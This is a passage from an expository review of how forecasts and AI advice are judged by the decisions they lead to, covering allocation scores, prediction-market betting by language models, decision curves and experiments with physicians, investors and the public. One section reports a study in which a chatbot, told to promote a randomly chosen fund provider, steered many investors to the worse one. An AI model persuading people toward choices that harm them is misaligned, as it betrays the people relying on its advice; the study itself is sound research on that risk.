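An official who divides a fixed stock of ventilators between states can't decide about each state separately, as a grower can about each night, because a unit sent to one state is no longer available to another. Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2024) built a score for this decision in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*. The official wants to minimise the total unmet need, and the best plan under a forecast makes the chance of a shortage the same in every state. If one state had a higher chance than another, moving a unit there would reduce the expected unmet need. The allocation score is the unmet need that results from this plan, minus the need that would have gone unmet even with perfect foresight.

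Their example has two locations. The forecast of need at each is an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail, and the means are 1 and 4. For such forecasts, the best plan divides the stock in proportion to the means, so 5 units are split into 1 and 4, and 10 units into 2 and 8. The actual needs turn out to be 1 and 10. With 5 units, 6 units of need go unmet, but no plan could have done better, so the score is 0. With 10 units, the second location is 2 units short. Perfect foresight would have left 1 unit of need unmet, so the score is the difference, 1.

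A forecast with means of 2 and 8 would lead to the same plans and scores, although it predicts twice as much need. This decision depends only on how the locations compare with each other. Standard scores assess each location separately and penalise an error in the overall level even when that error doesn't change the plan.

Gerding and colleagues applied the score to forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions that teams had submitted to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. They assumed that each admission needed one unit of some supply and that officials had 15,000 units to divide among the states. The standard score for these forecasts is the weighted interval score, which rewards narrow ranges that contain the actual number.

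For 3 January 2022, near the peak of the Omicron wave, a model called JHUAPL-Bucky ranked second best of ten on the standard score but third worst for allocation. Its forecasts were close to the actual numbers in many states, but the plan based on them sent too much to states such as Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California, leaving 1,358 units of avoidable unmet need. The best plan left 669 units and was based on forecasts from CU-select, which ranked only fourth on the standard score. CU-select tended to predict too few admissions, but errors in the same direction across most states do little harm to the division of a fixed supply.

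A forecast has value only if it improves on what people would do without it. Officials could have ignored the forecasts and allocated by population, using free census data. That would have left 865 units of avoidable unmet need that day, less than with nine of the ten models. Over 13 weeks, allocating by population left an average of 464 units, and no individual model did better. Only the Hub's main ensemble, which combines the teams' forecasts, left less, with an average of 389.

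The week in January is an extreme case. Averaged over the 13 weeks, the same four models ranked highest on both scores, though in a different order. The teams also did not know their forecasts would be scored this way, and Gerding and colleagues had to fill in each distribution from the 23 points submitted, so a team that had aimed for good allocations might have produced better ones. The score treats a unit of unmet need as equally bad everywhere, so it does not account for fairness between states.

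### Scores that rank forecasters as users would

Few forecasters know exactly who will use their forecasts, so a general score would be useful if it ranked forecasters as users would. In *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) worked out when a score does this. They call a score decision-aligned if, for some weighting of the possible users, it always ranks forecasters in the same order as those users' average payoff.

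For yes-or-no decisions, the Brier score, the logarithmic score and accuracy all qualify, with the weights described in the previous section. Expected calibration error, a popular measure of the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, does not qualify. A user's payoff from one case depends only on the forecast for that case, but whether changing that forecast improves calibration also depends on the other forecasts in its group.

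None of the seven standard scores that Schneider and colleagues examined is aligned with picking the best few from a long list, as a recommender system does. A candidate far down the list can change each of these scores, even though only the candidates at the top affect the payoff. Allocating supplies is similar because the forecasts matter only relative to each other.

Their remedy is to choose a plausible weighting of users and score each model by its average payoff across them. They tested this on a wind farm that sells power a day ahead, where payoffs depended on the electricity market and differed from those the scores assumed. They used Kendall's τ to compare each score's ranking of the models with the ranking by actual payoff. τ is 1 when two rankings match, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. The median τ was −0.16 for the logarithmic score and −0.24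 for calibration error, so picking a model by either would have been slightly worse than picking at random. The two scores built on assumed users had medians of 0.16, the highest of the eight scores tested. But a τ of 0.16 means that only 58% of pairs of models are ranked correctly, and both scores had negative values in some tests. They did better on two lending tasks. Making assumptions about users therefore helps, but it is a weak substitute for using their real payoffs when those vary as much as they do in an electricity market.

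### Betting returns

Prediction markets supply real payoffs. A contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so its price is roughly the market's probability for the event. An evaluator can compare a forecaster's probability with the price at the time to work out which bet to make and what it would have earned.

Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) did this for language models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*. For their benchmark, Prophet Arena, they gave 23 models and variants the same news and prices for 1,367 events, mostly in sport, and asked for probabilities. They calculated each model's Brier score and its average return from betting a dollar on every market, choosing "yes" if the model's probability was above the price and "no" otherwise. The ranks below are out of 24 because they include the market's prices as a forecaster.

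| Forecaster | Brier score (rank) | Return per dollar (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.184 (1) | 0.943 (6) |
| Market prices | 0.187 (3) | 0.899 (10) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 (10) | 0.982 (1) |
| GPT-4o | 0.198 (16) | 0.970 (2) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 (20) | 0.805 (24) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 (24) | 0.884 (14) |

Every return is below 1, so none of the models did as well as keeping the money. The order of the returns means little, because a dollar spent on 2-cent contracts pays either $50 or nothing, and a few such wins can move a model many places. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.1 runs from 0.889 to 1.075, which includes the returns of more than half the models.

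Rankings by Brier score and by betting return could differ even with unlimited data. Yang and colleagues give the example of an event with a true probability of 60% and a price of 50 cents. Forecaster A says 45% and forecaster B says 90%. A is closer to the truth and has the better expected Brier score, 0.2625 against 0.33. But A's forecast is below the price, so A bets on "no" and gets back 80 cents per dollar on average, while B bets on "yes" and gets back $1.20. Under this rule, the return depends only on which side of the price a forecast falls, so B's large overestimate doesn't reduce B's return.

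A different betting rule brings profit and accuracy closer together. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, proved that every strictly proper scoring rule has a matching way of betting that makes an expected profit whenever the forecaster beats the market on that score, provided trading costs are small. For the Brier score and a yes-or-no event, the rule is to buy 2(p − q) contracts, where p is the forecast and q the price, and to bet on "no" if the number is negative. Ignoring trading costs, the profit is then

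(market's Brier score − forecaster's Brier score) + (p − q)².

In the example, the market's expected Brier score is 0.25. A loses one cent (−0.0125 + 0.0025), and B makes eight cents (−0.08 + 0.16). The second term in each sum is never negative, so a forecaster who beats the market on the Brier score always has an expected profit. But a forecaster who is less accurate than the market, like B, can also make money by disagreeing with it strongly enough, so profit under this rule does not prove accuracy.

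Gu and colleagues tried several betting rules on 94,453 forecasts by 18 more recent models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each beat the market's Brier score by less than 0.01. Gemini 3.1 Pro's simulated returns were 24 to 39 percentage points higher with the Brier-based rule than with four simpler rules, such as betting only on the largest disagreements. One version of GPT-5.5 scored slightly worse than the market but still returned 16.8%. The simulations assume that bets don't move prices, which holds only for small bets.

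In those studies the researchers fixed the betting rule, but *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 of real money each and let them choose their own bets. Over eight weeks on the exchange Kalshi, the models lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. On a rival exchange, Polymarket, where they started four weeks later and could search for markets instead of working from a fixed list, they lost an average of 1.1%. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, object that profit mixes accuracy with timing, bet size and appetite for risk, and they prefer to compare a model's Brier score with the market's. Their objection is sound for deciding whether to trust the probabilities in some other decision, but someone choosing a model to trade with their savings would want the score to include all of these.

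Measuring accuracy alone also takes time. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that an 80% chance of detecting an edge of 0.02 over the market's Brier score requires about 350 resolved predictions, and an edge of 0.01 requires four times as many. The edges in Gu and colleagues' data were smaller than 0.01.

Accuracy scores and trading profits sometimes favor the same forecast. According to Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Kalshi's prices before the 2024 US presidential election had better Brier scores than the leading poll-based models, and a trader who bet against Kalshi based on any of those models would have lost money. This agreement was close to inevitable. The markets gave Donald Trump a higher chance than the models did, and he won nationally and in all seven battleground states. When there is effectively one outcome,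 the forecast nearer to it gets the better score, and anyone who bets against that forecast loses. A fairer test came from 24 races for the House of Representatives, where the polling model FiveThirtyEight had a better Brier score than Kalshi's prices (0.192 against 0.241), and a trader who followed the model would have made a profit.

### Net benefit and decision curves

A missed cancer has no market price, so evaluators of clinical risk models infer the payoffs from the level of risk at which someone would choose treatment. Suppose a patient would accept a treatment if the risk of disease were above 10% and refuse it if the risk were lower. At 10%, the expected benefit of treating a real case must equal the expected harm of treating a healthy person. There are nine healthy people for every real case at that risk, so the patient must consider a needless treatment one ninth as bad as a missed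 case.

Vickers and Elkin (2006) built a score on this reasoning in *Decision Curve Analysis*. With n patients and a threshold of p,

net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × p/(1 − p).

If a model flags 280 of 1,000 patients at a threshold of 10%, and 80 of them have the disease, the net benefit is 0.08 − 0.20 × (0.1/0.9), or about 0.058. This is equivalent to finding 58 cases per 1,000 patients without treating anyone unnecessarily. Net benefit and relative economic value both come from the cost-loss model, but net benefit measures the gain over treating no one and is not rescaled against perfect foresight.

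To interpret the model's net benefit of 0.058, an evaluator must compare it with the net benefit of treating nobody, which is always zero, and that of treating everybody. A decision curve plots all three against the threshold. Suppose 120 of the 1,000 patients have the disease, and the model performs as follows at four thresholds.

| Threshold | True positives | False positives | Net benefit of model | Net benefit of treating everyone |
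|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 115 | 750 | 0.100 | 0.102 |
| 5% | 105 | 500 | 0.079 | 0.074 |
| 10% | 80 | 200 | 0.058 | 0.022 |
| 20% | 55 | 80 | 0.035 | −0.100 |

To read the curve, a doctor decides which thresholds are reasonable for the treatment and then looks for the highest line in that range. For a treatment with moderate side effects, the range might be 5% to 20%, and the model is best throughout. For a harmless pill that people would take at a risk of 2%, treating everyone is slightly better. The model puts 135 patients below 2%, but 5 of them (3.7%) have the disease, so following the model leaves untreated some patients who would want the pill.

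The most common objection is that nobody knows the right threshold. Vickers and Elkin respond by plotting a curve across thresholds. A doctor needs only a range of reasonable thresholds, and often one strategy is best across all of it. If the lines cross within that range, the best strategy depends on the patient's preferences, and a score that hid this would be misleading. In *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves*, Kerr and colleagues (2016) also warn against picking the threshold at which the model looks best, because the threshold should be based on the harms and benefits of treatment.

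Differences in net benefit, which other critics consider too small to interpret, can be converted into numbers of treatments or tests. At a threshold of 10%, the model's advantage over treating everyone is 0.036. Multiplying by nine converts this to 320 fewer needless treatments per 1,000 patients, after allowing for the 40 cases the model misses. Dividing 1 by 0.036 gives 28, so if the model needs a blood test, an evaluator can ask whether finding the equivalent of one more case justifies 28 blood tests. The formula otherwise leaves out the test's inconvenience and side effects, though an evaluator can subtract them.

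Some statisticians want confidence intervals on decision curves. Defenders of the method reply that a doctor who must choose today should take the strategy with the highest expected net benefit, however uncertain the estimate. That argument holds for an immediate choice, but a hospital that can wait still needs the intervals to judge whether to collect more data first.

The hardest objection to answer is that net benefit gives every true positive the same credit, as if treatment helped all sick patients equally. A patient at very high risk may be too ill for treatment to work, and a model that finds many such patients will have a high net benefit but save few lives. Records of who fell ill can't correct this, because they don't show how the same patients would have fared with a different treatment.

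### Real users and outcomes that react

All these results assume a user who does exactly what the forecast implies. Real users may do better, like the grower who learned from records to discount forecaster B's probabilities, or they may do worse. If people stop listening after several false alarms, a forecast that misses more events but rarely gives false alarms might serve them better than the one with the higher calculated value. An archive of forecasts and outcomes doesn't show how people respond to the forecasts.

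The design also requires that the user's action not change the predicted event. Growers can't affect the frost, but doctors and health officials act to change what happens. Gerding and colleagues restricted their score to supplies such as hospital beds and ventilators for this reason. Vaccines would reduce admissions, and the forecast would look wrong because people had acted on it. Similarly, if an alarm on a hospital ward predicts that a patient will collapse and a nurse prevents it, the records show a false positive.

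A harmful model can look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2025) gives as its main example a model that predicts how long cancer patients will survive. Doctors use it to spare patients with a poor outlook the side effects of intensive radiotherapy. But these patients have fast-growing tumours, which respond particularly well to radiation, so the doctors withhold treatment from the people it would help most.

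Suppose a hospital treats 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. Two years later, 40 of the first group and 70 of the second are alive. A model trained on these records correctly predicts survival rates of 40% and 70%. The hospital then stops treating patients with a predicted survival below 50%, and only 20 of the next 100 with fast-growing tumours survive, so using the model has led to 20 more deaths. Yet the area under the curve, the usual measure of how well a model separates survivors from the rest, rises from 0.65 to 0.75, because the patients with the worse prediction now die more often.

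A calibration check would detect the change, because the model predicts 40% survival and only 20% of patients survive. But an engineer might treat this as ordinary drift and retrain the model on the new records. The retrained model would predict 20%, look calibrated again, and give doctors an even stronger reason to withhold treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that if a model is equally well calibrated before and after a hospital adopts it, using it has not helped patients, because those with a given prediction fare no differently than before.

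An assumed decision rule can't fix this, because the hospital's original records contain no untreated patients with fast-growing tumours. The records alone therefore don't show what would happen to the same kind of patient under each treatment. Estimating that requires either strong assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others, or a trial that randomizes who gets the treatment or whose doctor sees the prediction.

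## Experiments in which people decide with the advice in hand

An experiment can directly measure how people decide with advice, even if they misread or ignore it. Researchers choose a task with decisions they can score, randomly assign participants to groups that get different advice or none, and compare the groups' average scores. Random assignment matters because people who seek advice may be more careful or more confused than people who don't, and so would decide differently even without it. Comparing a group that got advice with one that got none gives the behavioural value of the advice.

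The BabyTalk project ran experiments of this kind in neonatal intensive care, where clinicians chose actions after seeing a baby's condition described in text or shown in charts. One of its programs, BT-45, turned 45 minutes of sensor readings into a short written summary. In *Making effective use of healthcare data using data-to-text technology*, Pauws, Gatt and colleagues (2018) give an example in which the program summarizes three minutes of readings in 23 words. The text mentions an injection of morphine, a brief slowing of the heart, a rise in blood pressure and a fall in blood oxygen, but omits two temperature readings that stayed the same. Clinicians' choices of action can show whether they needed the temperatures, which a comparison with a doctor's summary can't. Pauws and colleagues cite two studies in which clinicians made better decisions with experts' written summaries than with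 charts alone, so a generated summary that only led to decisions as good as those made with charts would still fall short of what text can do.

### Market digests and the trades that follow

In *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation*, Huang, Wang and Chen (2025) compared texts about the Taiwanese stock market by the trades investors made after reading them. They transcribed 30 days of broadcasts by financial journalists. These were morning briefs, which summarise the previous session and overnight events, and closing reports, which interpret the day's trading and look ahead to the next session. They also had GPT-4o write its own briefs and reports from news articles, in two versions. One covered the stocks with the most striking trading figures, such as the largest price swings, and the other covered the companies the journalist had mentioned.

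Three language models and three people with two to seven years of investing experience acted as investors. After reading each text, they picked any stocks they were confident would rise or fall by a deadline. The deadline was the close of trading for a morning brief and the next day's opening for a closing report. A "buy" counted as correct if the stock rose by more than 0.55%, and a "sell" if it fell by more than 0.50%. The investors could not consult other sources. The table gives the percentage of each investor's picks that were correct.

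| Investor | Morning: journalist | Morning: GPT-4o, striking stocks | Morning: GPT-4o, journalist's companies | Closing: journalist | Closing: GPT-4o, striking stocks | Closing: GPT-4o, journalist's companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.9 | 46.0 | 48.0 | 65.6 | 55.6 | 60.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.9 | 47.0 | 42.4 | 61.6 | 54.4 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o | 42.4 | 42.5 | 43.2 | 58.5 | 56.9 | 55.2 |
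| Person A | 39.6 | 43.1 | 48.6 | 47.6 | 49.0 | 56.7 |
| Person B | 36.7 | 45.1 | 40.2 | 50.8 | 49.4 | 53.5 |
| Person C | 34.4 | 49.3 | 48.4 | 42.2 | 75.0 | 54.2 |

None of the six did best with a journalist's morning brief. All three models did best with the journalists' closing reports, but none of the people did. An evaluator who used model investors in place of people would therefore have chosen a different closing report than one who tested people.

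The results for the people are weak evidence, however. They averaged between three and four trades per closing report, or about 110 each over 30 days. If every trade were an independent bet, the difference between two of one person's percentages would have a margin of error of about 13 points. All the differences for A and B in the closing reports are smaller than that. Stocks also tend to rise and fall together, so three purchases on the same morning are closer to one bet than to three. Person C's 75% stands out, but it may rest on fewer trades, because investors could sit out any day and Huang and colleagues give the number of trades only as an average over all three people.

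Counting people instead of trades gives no firmer result. If the three closing reports were equally useful, each person would have a two-in-three chance of doing best with one of GPT-4o's two versions, and there would be about a 30% chance that all three people did. More days of trading would give a better estimate of how A, B and C each respond to the texts, but the sample would still be only three people. An experiment of this size can show that the method is workable and might detect a very large effect, but it can't establish which text is better for investors in general.

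The score doesn't reflect how many trades were made or how much money they would have earned. After a journalist's morning brief, the models made about 17 trades each and got 42% right on average, or about 7 correct picks. After GPT-4o's brief on striking stocks, they made about 5 and got 45% right, or about 2 correct picks. Nobody traded without a text, so the study can't show whether any digest was better than none. The guidelines also warned people that several texts might describe the same day, so something they read in one could have influenced their trades after another.

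Huang and colleagues draw stronger conclusions than these data support. They report that covering the journalist's companies consistently made GPT-4o's morning briefs more useful, but the briefs that did so beat the other version for only three of the six investors. They also say in the abstract that teams of people and models got the best results, but they report results only for investors working alone.

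### A choice with a dominated option

A much larger experiment, run in April and May 2026, gave people a choice with an unambiguous right answer. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) gave each investor 100 tokens in each of six periods. Investors first decided how many tokens, at least 15, to put into an index fund every period, and the rest earned nothing. In each period the index had a 70% chance of rising by 30% and otherwise fell by 10%. Investors then chose between two providers whose funds tracked this index. Provider A took 2 tokens from each purchase and 9% of the final value, while Provider B took 6 tokens and 3%.

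If someone invests x tokens per period, the fund pays out

(x − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × G,

where G depends only on how the index moves. For an investor who puts in 100 tokens, A pays 98 × 0.91 × G, or 89.18G, and B pays 94 × 0.97 × G, or 91.18G. B therefore pays about 2% more whether the market booms or crashes. For someone who puts in 50 tokens, A pays 43.68G and B pays 42.68G, so A is better in every case. The better provider changes between 66 and 67 tokens.

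An option is dominated if another option pays more whatever happens. An evaluator can therefore score a choice by assuming only that the person wants more money. When someone picks the safer of two ordinary funds, an evaluator can't tell whether they misunderstood the funds or dislike risk. In this experiment, the right provider doesn't depend on an investor's tolerance for risk or beliefs about the chance of a crash. The score also doesn't depend on how the index moved, so luck in the market can't improve it. The researchers had investors fix their amounts before seeing the exact fees or receiving any advice, because a change in the amount could have changed the right answer.

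Of the 3,700 participants, 2,300 were investors, and the rest played advisers or banks. Some investors received no advice. Others chatted with an adviser, either a chatbot or a human, whose task was to promote a provider the researchers had picked at random. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, and its instructions included the fees and the amount the investor had chosen. The human advisers were either ordinary participants or people who reported working as financial advisers, and they earned £2.50 if the investor chose the provider they promoted.

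Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better provider. The table shows the percentage who did so with each kind of advice.

| Adviser | Adviser promoted the better provider | Adviser promoted the worse provider |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with neutral presentation | 87.2 | 34.4 |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0 | 35.2 |
| Ordinary participant | 80.1 | 48.8 |
| Professional adviser | 82.2 | 38.4 |

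Depending on its instructions, the chatbot's advice could raise the share of correct choices by about 24 percentage points or lower it by about 29. A test of its knowledge would not have shown this, because GPT-5 mini was right 99% of the time when Greubel and colleagues asked it neutrally which provider was better for 1,000 randomly drawn amounts.

Disclosing a conflict of interest did not protect investors. In the bank version, investors knew that another participant, in the role of the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice, but they did not know which choice would trigger it. They followed the chatbot about as often as investors who saw the neutral version. Professional advisers were nearly as persuasive as the chatbot when they promoted the worse provider, but only 200 investors met one, so the comparison is imprecise.

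The average of 63.7% combines two groups of investors with very different results. Those who had put in at least 67 tokens, for whom B was better, chose correctly 87.7% of the time without advice. Those who had put in less, for whom A was better, chose correctly only 28.1% of the time, which is worse than chance. Greubel and colleagues suggest that many people just chose the lower percentage fee. That rule would have been right for 57% of investors in the four main groups, so a correct choice is poor evidence that someone understood the fees. A high rate of correct choices without advice also didn't mean that a group was hard to mislead. Among those for whom B was better, the rate fell from 87.7% to 48.4% when the neutral chatbot promoted A.

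The stakes were very small. An investor who put in all 100 tokens and chose the wrong provider lost about 22 tokens on average, worth less than six pence. People might check a recommendation more carefully before committing their pension. But real differences in annual fees also look small, and savers overlook them even though they compound over decades.

Experiments with a dominated option, one that is worse than another in some respect and better in none, show how easily advice can lead people into or out of a clear mistake. Most advice concerns options that each have some advantage, so it can't be scored by counting how often people choose a dominated one.

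### Physicians and cases with several good answers

A medical treatment is rarely better than the alternatives on every outcome, so trials with physicians usually rely on experts to judge what a good decision is. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, and half could also use GPT-4.

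For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis, and up to three next steps. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored each part. They accepted more than one correct answer and gave partial credit for a plausible final diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjusting for differences between physicians and cases, the estimated gain was 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 8.

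GPT-4 scored 92% when the researchers gave it the same cases directly. That score alone would have suggested a much larger gain for the physicians. They may have asked poor questions, or stuck to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested neither explanation. It also notes that the interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one, so the trial doesn't show that GPT-4 made no difference. The comparison with GPT-4 alone is also uneven, because the researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts, while the physicians wrote their own.

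The same group found a benefit in a second trial, on how to manage patients. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a two-centimetre lump found in a patient's lung during a hospital stay. An immediate biopsy makes sense for someone who is unlikely to come back. A patient who wants to avoid an invasive procedure might have a scan instead, and monitoring the lump with repeated imaging may be best for someone with a short life expectancy.

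Because several plans can be acceptable, a panel of five experts wrote a rubric for each of the five cases and gave points for every answer they considered reasonable. The 46 physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, against 35.7% for the 46 without it. The adjusted difference was 6.5 percentage points (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, so this time the physicians who used it did about as well as the model. The physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case than those without it.

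It is unclear how much of this gain reflects better decisions. The rubrics rewarded comprehensive answers and did not penalize wrong ones. A physician who copied several of GPT-4's suggestions could therefore score higher than one who named the single best plan, even though a patient can follow only one plan. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians with GPT-4 may have scored higher simply because they wrote more. Writing more could help less in the diagnosis trial, which capped the number of diagnoses and next steps. This difference in scoring may partly explain why only the management trial found a benefit, although *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* also lists the task, the available information and how physicians used the model as possible reasons.

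An experiment that scores decisions with a rubric has many of the problems of grading text, though the text is now the physician's answer instead of the adviser's. This is an improvement because the score reflects what the physician took from the advice, but the score is still a process measure that depends on the panel's idea of a good plan.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a clearer gain, using a simpler score and a later model. In it, 46 physicians answered questions about cases, first alone and then with a language model's help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Changes from wrong to right outnumbered changes from right to wrong by nearly five to one. But physicians whose first answer was wrong adopted the model's correct advice only 64.3% of the time. Some of the improvement may also have come from considering each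 case a second time.

### Members of the public

People without medical training have a harder task than the physicians, because they must also work out which facts to mention. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten written scenarios about a person with symptoms. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they thought relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The study randomly assigned participants to consult one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to use whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website.

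When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the best course of action in 56.3%. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and worse at naming conditions. So the advice seems to have worsened people's understanding of the problem without changing how well they acted on it.

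The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message lacked information the model needed, and the person added symptoms later in only 7 of those. Even when the model mentioned a relevant condition, people often left it out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and people had little success picking out the right ones. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

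Part of the gap between 94.9% and 34.5% may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, so longer lists were more likely to be correct, and people listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The gap for the course of action is much smaller, and it doesn't have this problem because everyone had to choose exactly one.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) attributes results like these to tests that begin after somebody has put the patient's problem into clear words. Doctors do that work when they take a patient's history. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history alone matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A model that receives a finished scenario skips this stage, so its score doesn't measure how well it would question a worried person who doesn't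 know which details matter.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now well out of date. A newer model might ask better questions and lose less information, but higher scores on fully written scenarios wouldn't show that. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested a newer system, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, on 60 scenarios in 16 variations each. The system recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. In borderline cases, its recommendations shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the scenario mentioned friends or relatives who played down the symptoms. No members of the public took part, so the test can't show whether people who consult the system now choose better than people who use a search engine.

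### What participants need to know

Researchers often go beyond comparing groups and conclude that people relied on the advice too much or too little. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that this conclusion requires a properly specified decision problem, meaning one where an ideal reasoner with the same information as the participants could work out the best decision. Participants must therefore know the available actions, the possible states, the payoffs, and enough about how the advice relates to the truth to judge how likely each state is. Without that information, a participant who fails to choose the best action may not have made a mistake.

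One example is an experiment in which people decide whether to book a flight that might be delayed. Booking scores 0.5 if the flight is on time and −1 if it is late. Not booking scores −0.5 if the flight is on time and 0.8 if it is late. With these payoffs, booking is the better choice only if the chance of a delay is below about 36%. Suppose the AI gives a 40% chance of delay and a participant books. A researcher who knows the payoffs would call this an error. But if nobody told the participant the payoffs, they may have reasoned, correctly, that the flight would probably be on time.

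Hullman and colleagues reviewed 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. In 39 of them, the researchers judged people's decisions to be flawed in some way. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information to identify the best decision, and 3 of those did so only for some groups. Four others didn't describe their instructions in enough detail to tell. Seven of the 39 rewarded participants using the same scoring rule they used to analyse the decisions, and 14 paid everyone the same however well they did.

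Even researchers who specified the problem properly often compared people with the wrong standard. Many treated 100% accuracy as the target, even though an ideal reasoner with the same information would also have made mistakes. Others told participants how accurate the AI had been on past data, then showed them cases on which its accuracy was different. Participants who noticed would have had good reason to distrust what they had been told.

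When participants have the necessary information, researchers can look for the step where they went wrong. People may start with mistaken beliefs about how common each outcome is. They may misread the advice, or read it correctly and change their beliefs by the wrong amount. They may also judge the odds well but still choose a poor action. These errors call for different remedies, since a clearer display helps someone who misread a number but does little for someone who doesn't know how the payoffs work.

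The fund experiment passes this test because investors had every number they needed to work out which provider would pay more. The market-digest study fails it because investors knew how the researchers would score a trade, but not how often the stocks in each kind of digest went on to rise. A bad trade therefore doesn't prove that they misused the text. Bean and colleagues paid all participants the same £2.25 and didn't specify how to weigh calling an ambulance needlessly against staying at home with a haemorrhage, so a participant who chose a more urgent option than the doctors did may have been sensibly cautious.

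These gaps matter less in a comparison between groups. If people choose at random between two sensible readings of the instructions, they will do so in every group, so a difference in average scores is still an effect of the advice. But the score may measure something the participants weren't trying to achieve.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

Participants in these experiments could not avoid the advice. Investors with an adviser had to send at least one message, and people in the model groups of the symptoms study had to consult the model at least once per scenario. Outside the laboratory, advice affects only those who ask for it, and they may be the ones who need it least. People outside the laboratory can also get a second opinion, whereas the digest investors could not look anything up and the fund investors heard from a single adviser, so both had fewer ways to check misleading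 advice.

The tasks also gave people little chance to learn whom to trust. A grower who uses the same frost forecast every night learns that frost comes on only 30% of the nights when the forecast gives a 60% chance. The fund investors chose once, and most sent the adviser a single message. One conversation can't show whether a bank whose chatbot kept recommending expensive funds would lose its customers' confidence after a few years or whether the customers would never notice.

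Screening narrows the sample as well. Greubel and colleagues left out 498 people who failed the comprehension questions or didn't finish. In a real bank, customers who don't understand the products still have to choose one, and they may be the easiest to help or to mislead.

Written medical cases leave out much of the work that comes before a decision. For the diagnosis trial, clinicians had already examined the patients, ordered the first tests and chosen what to write down. Someone reading about a headache isn't in pain or afraid of what it might mean, and can answer without arranging childcare or a lift to the hospital.

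Finally, these experiments usually score the decision but not its consequences. Ordering the wrong test in a vignette has no effect on anyone, but on a ward it takes up a nurse's time and may lead to an unnecessary procedure, unless the patient refuses the test or a colleague cancels it first.

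## Trials of advice in real clinics and courts

In a working clinic or court, researchers can follow a decision to its consequences, because the patient actually takes the medicine or the judge sets the bail. But they have less control. Professionals can ignore the advice or share it with colleagues who weren't meant to have it, and nobody sees what a different decision would have led to. Such trials are still rare. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (2026), a systematic review, includes 11 studies, and only 5 of them measured effects on patients.

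### Randomising professionals

Researchers testing AI advice in clinics often randomise clinicians rather than patients, so that each clinician has the advice for every patient or for none. Suppose a program comments on clinicians' notes, and a trial randomly chooses which patients' notes it checks. A clinician who learns something from the comments will treat later patients differently, including those whose notes the program doesn't check. Both groups of patients would benefit, so the difference between them would understate the program's effect.

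This makes the comparison less precise, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results and so aren't independent observations. With only a hundred or so clinicians to divide, the two groups are also more likely to differ by chance.

Clinicians who have the program may not follow its advice. Researchers usually compare everyone who was offered the advice with everyone who wasn't, because leaving out those who ignored it would undo the random assignment. The comparison measures the effect of offering the advice. Suppose following it would prevent 25% of bad outcomes, but clinicians follow it in only 20% of cases. If those cases are typical, offering the advice prevents 5% of bad outcomes, which is much harder to detect.

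When a clinician decides against a referral, nobody sees what it would have led to, just as nobody sees the result of a biopsy that a doctor decides against. A randomised trial can still compare the groups' average outcomes, but those averages don't show which individual decisions were right.

### AI Consult at Penda Health

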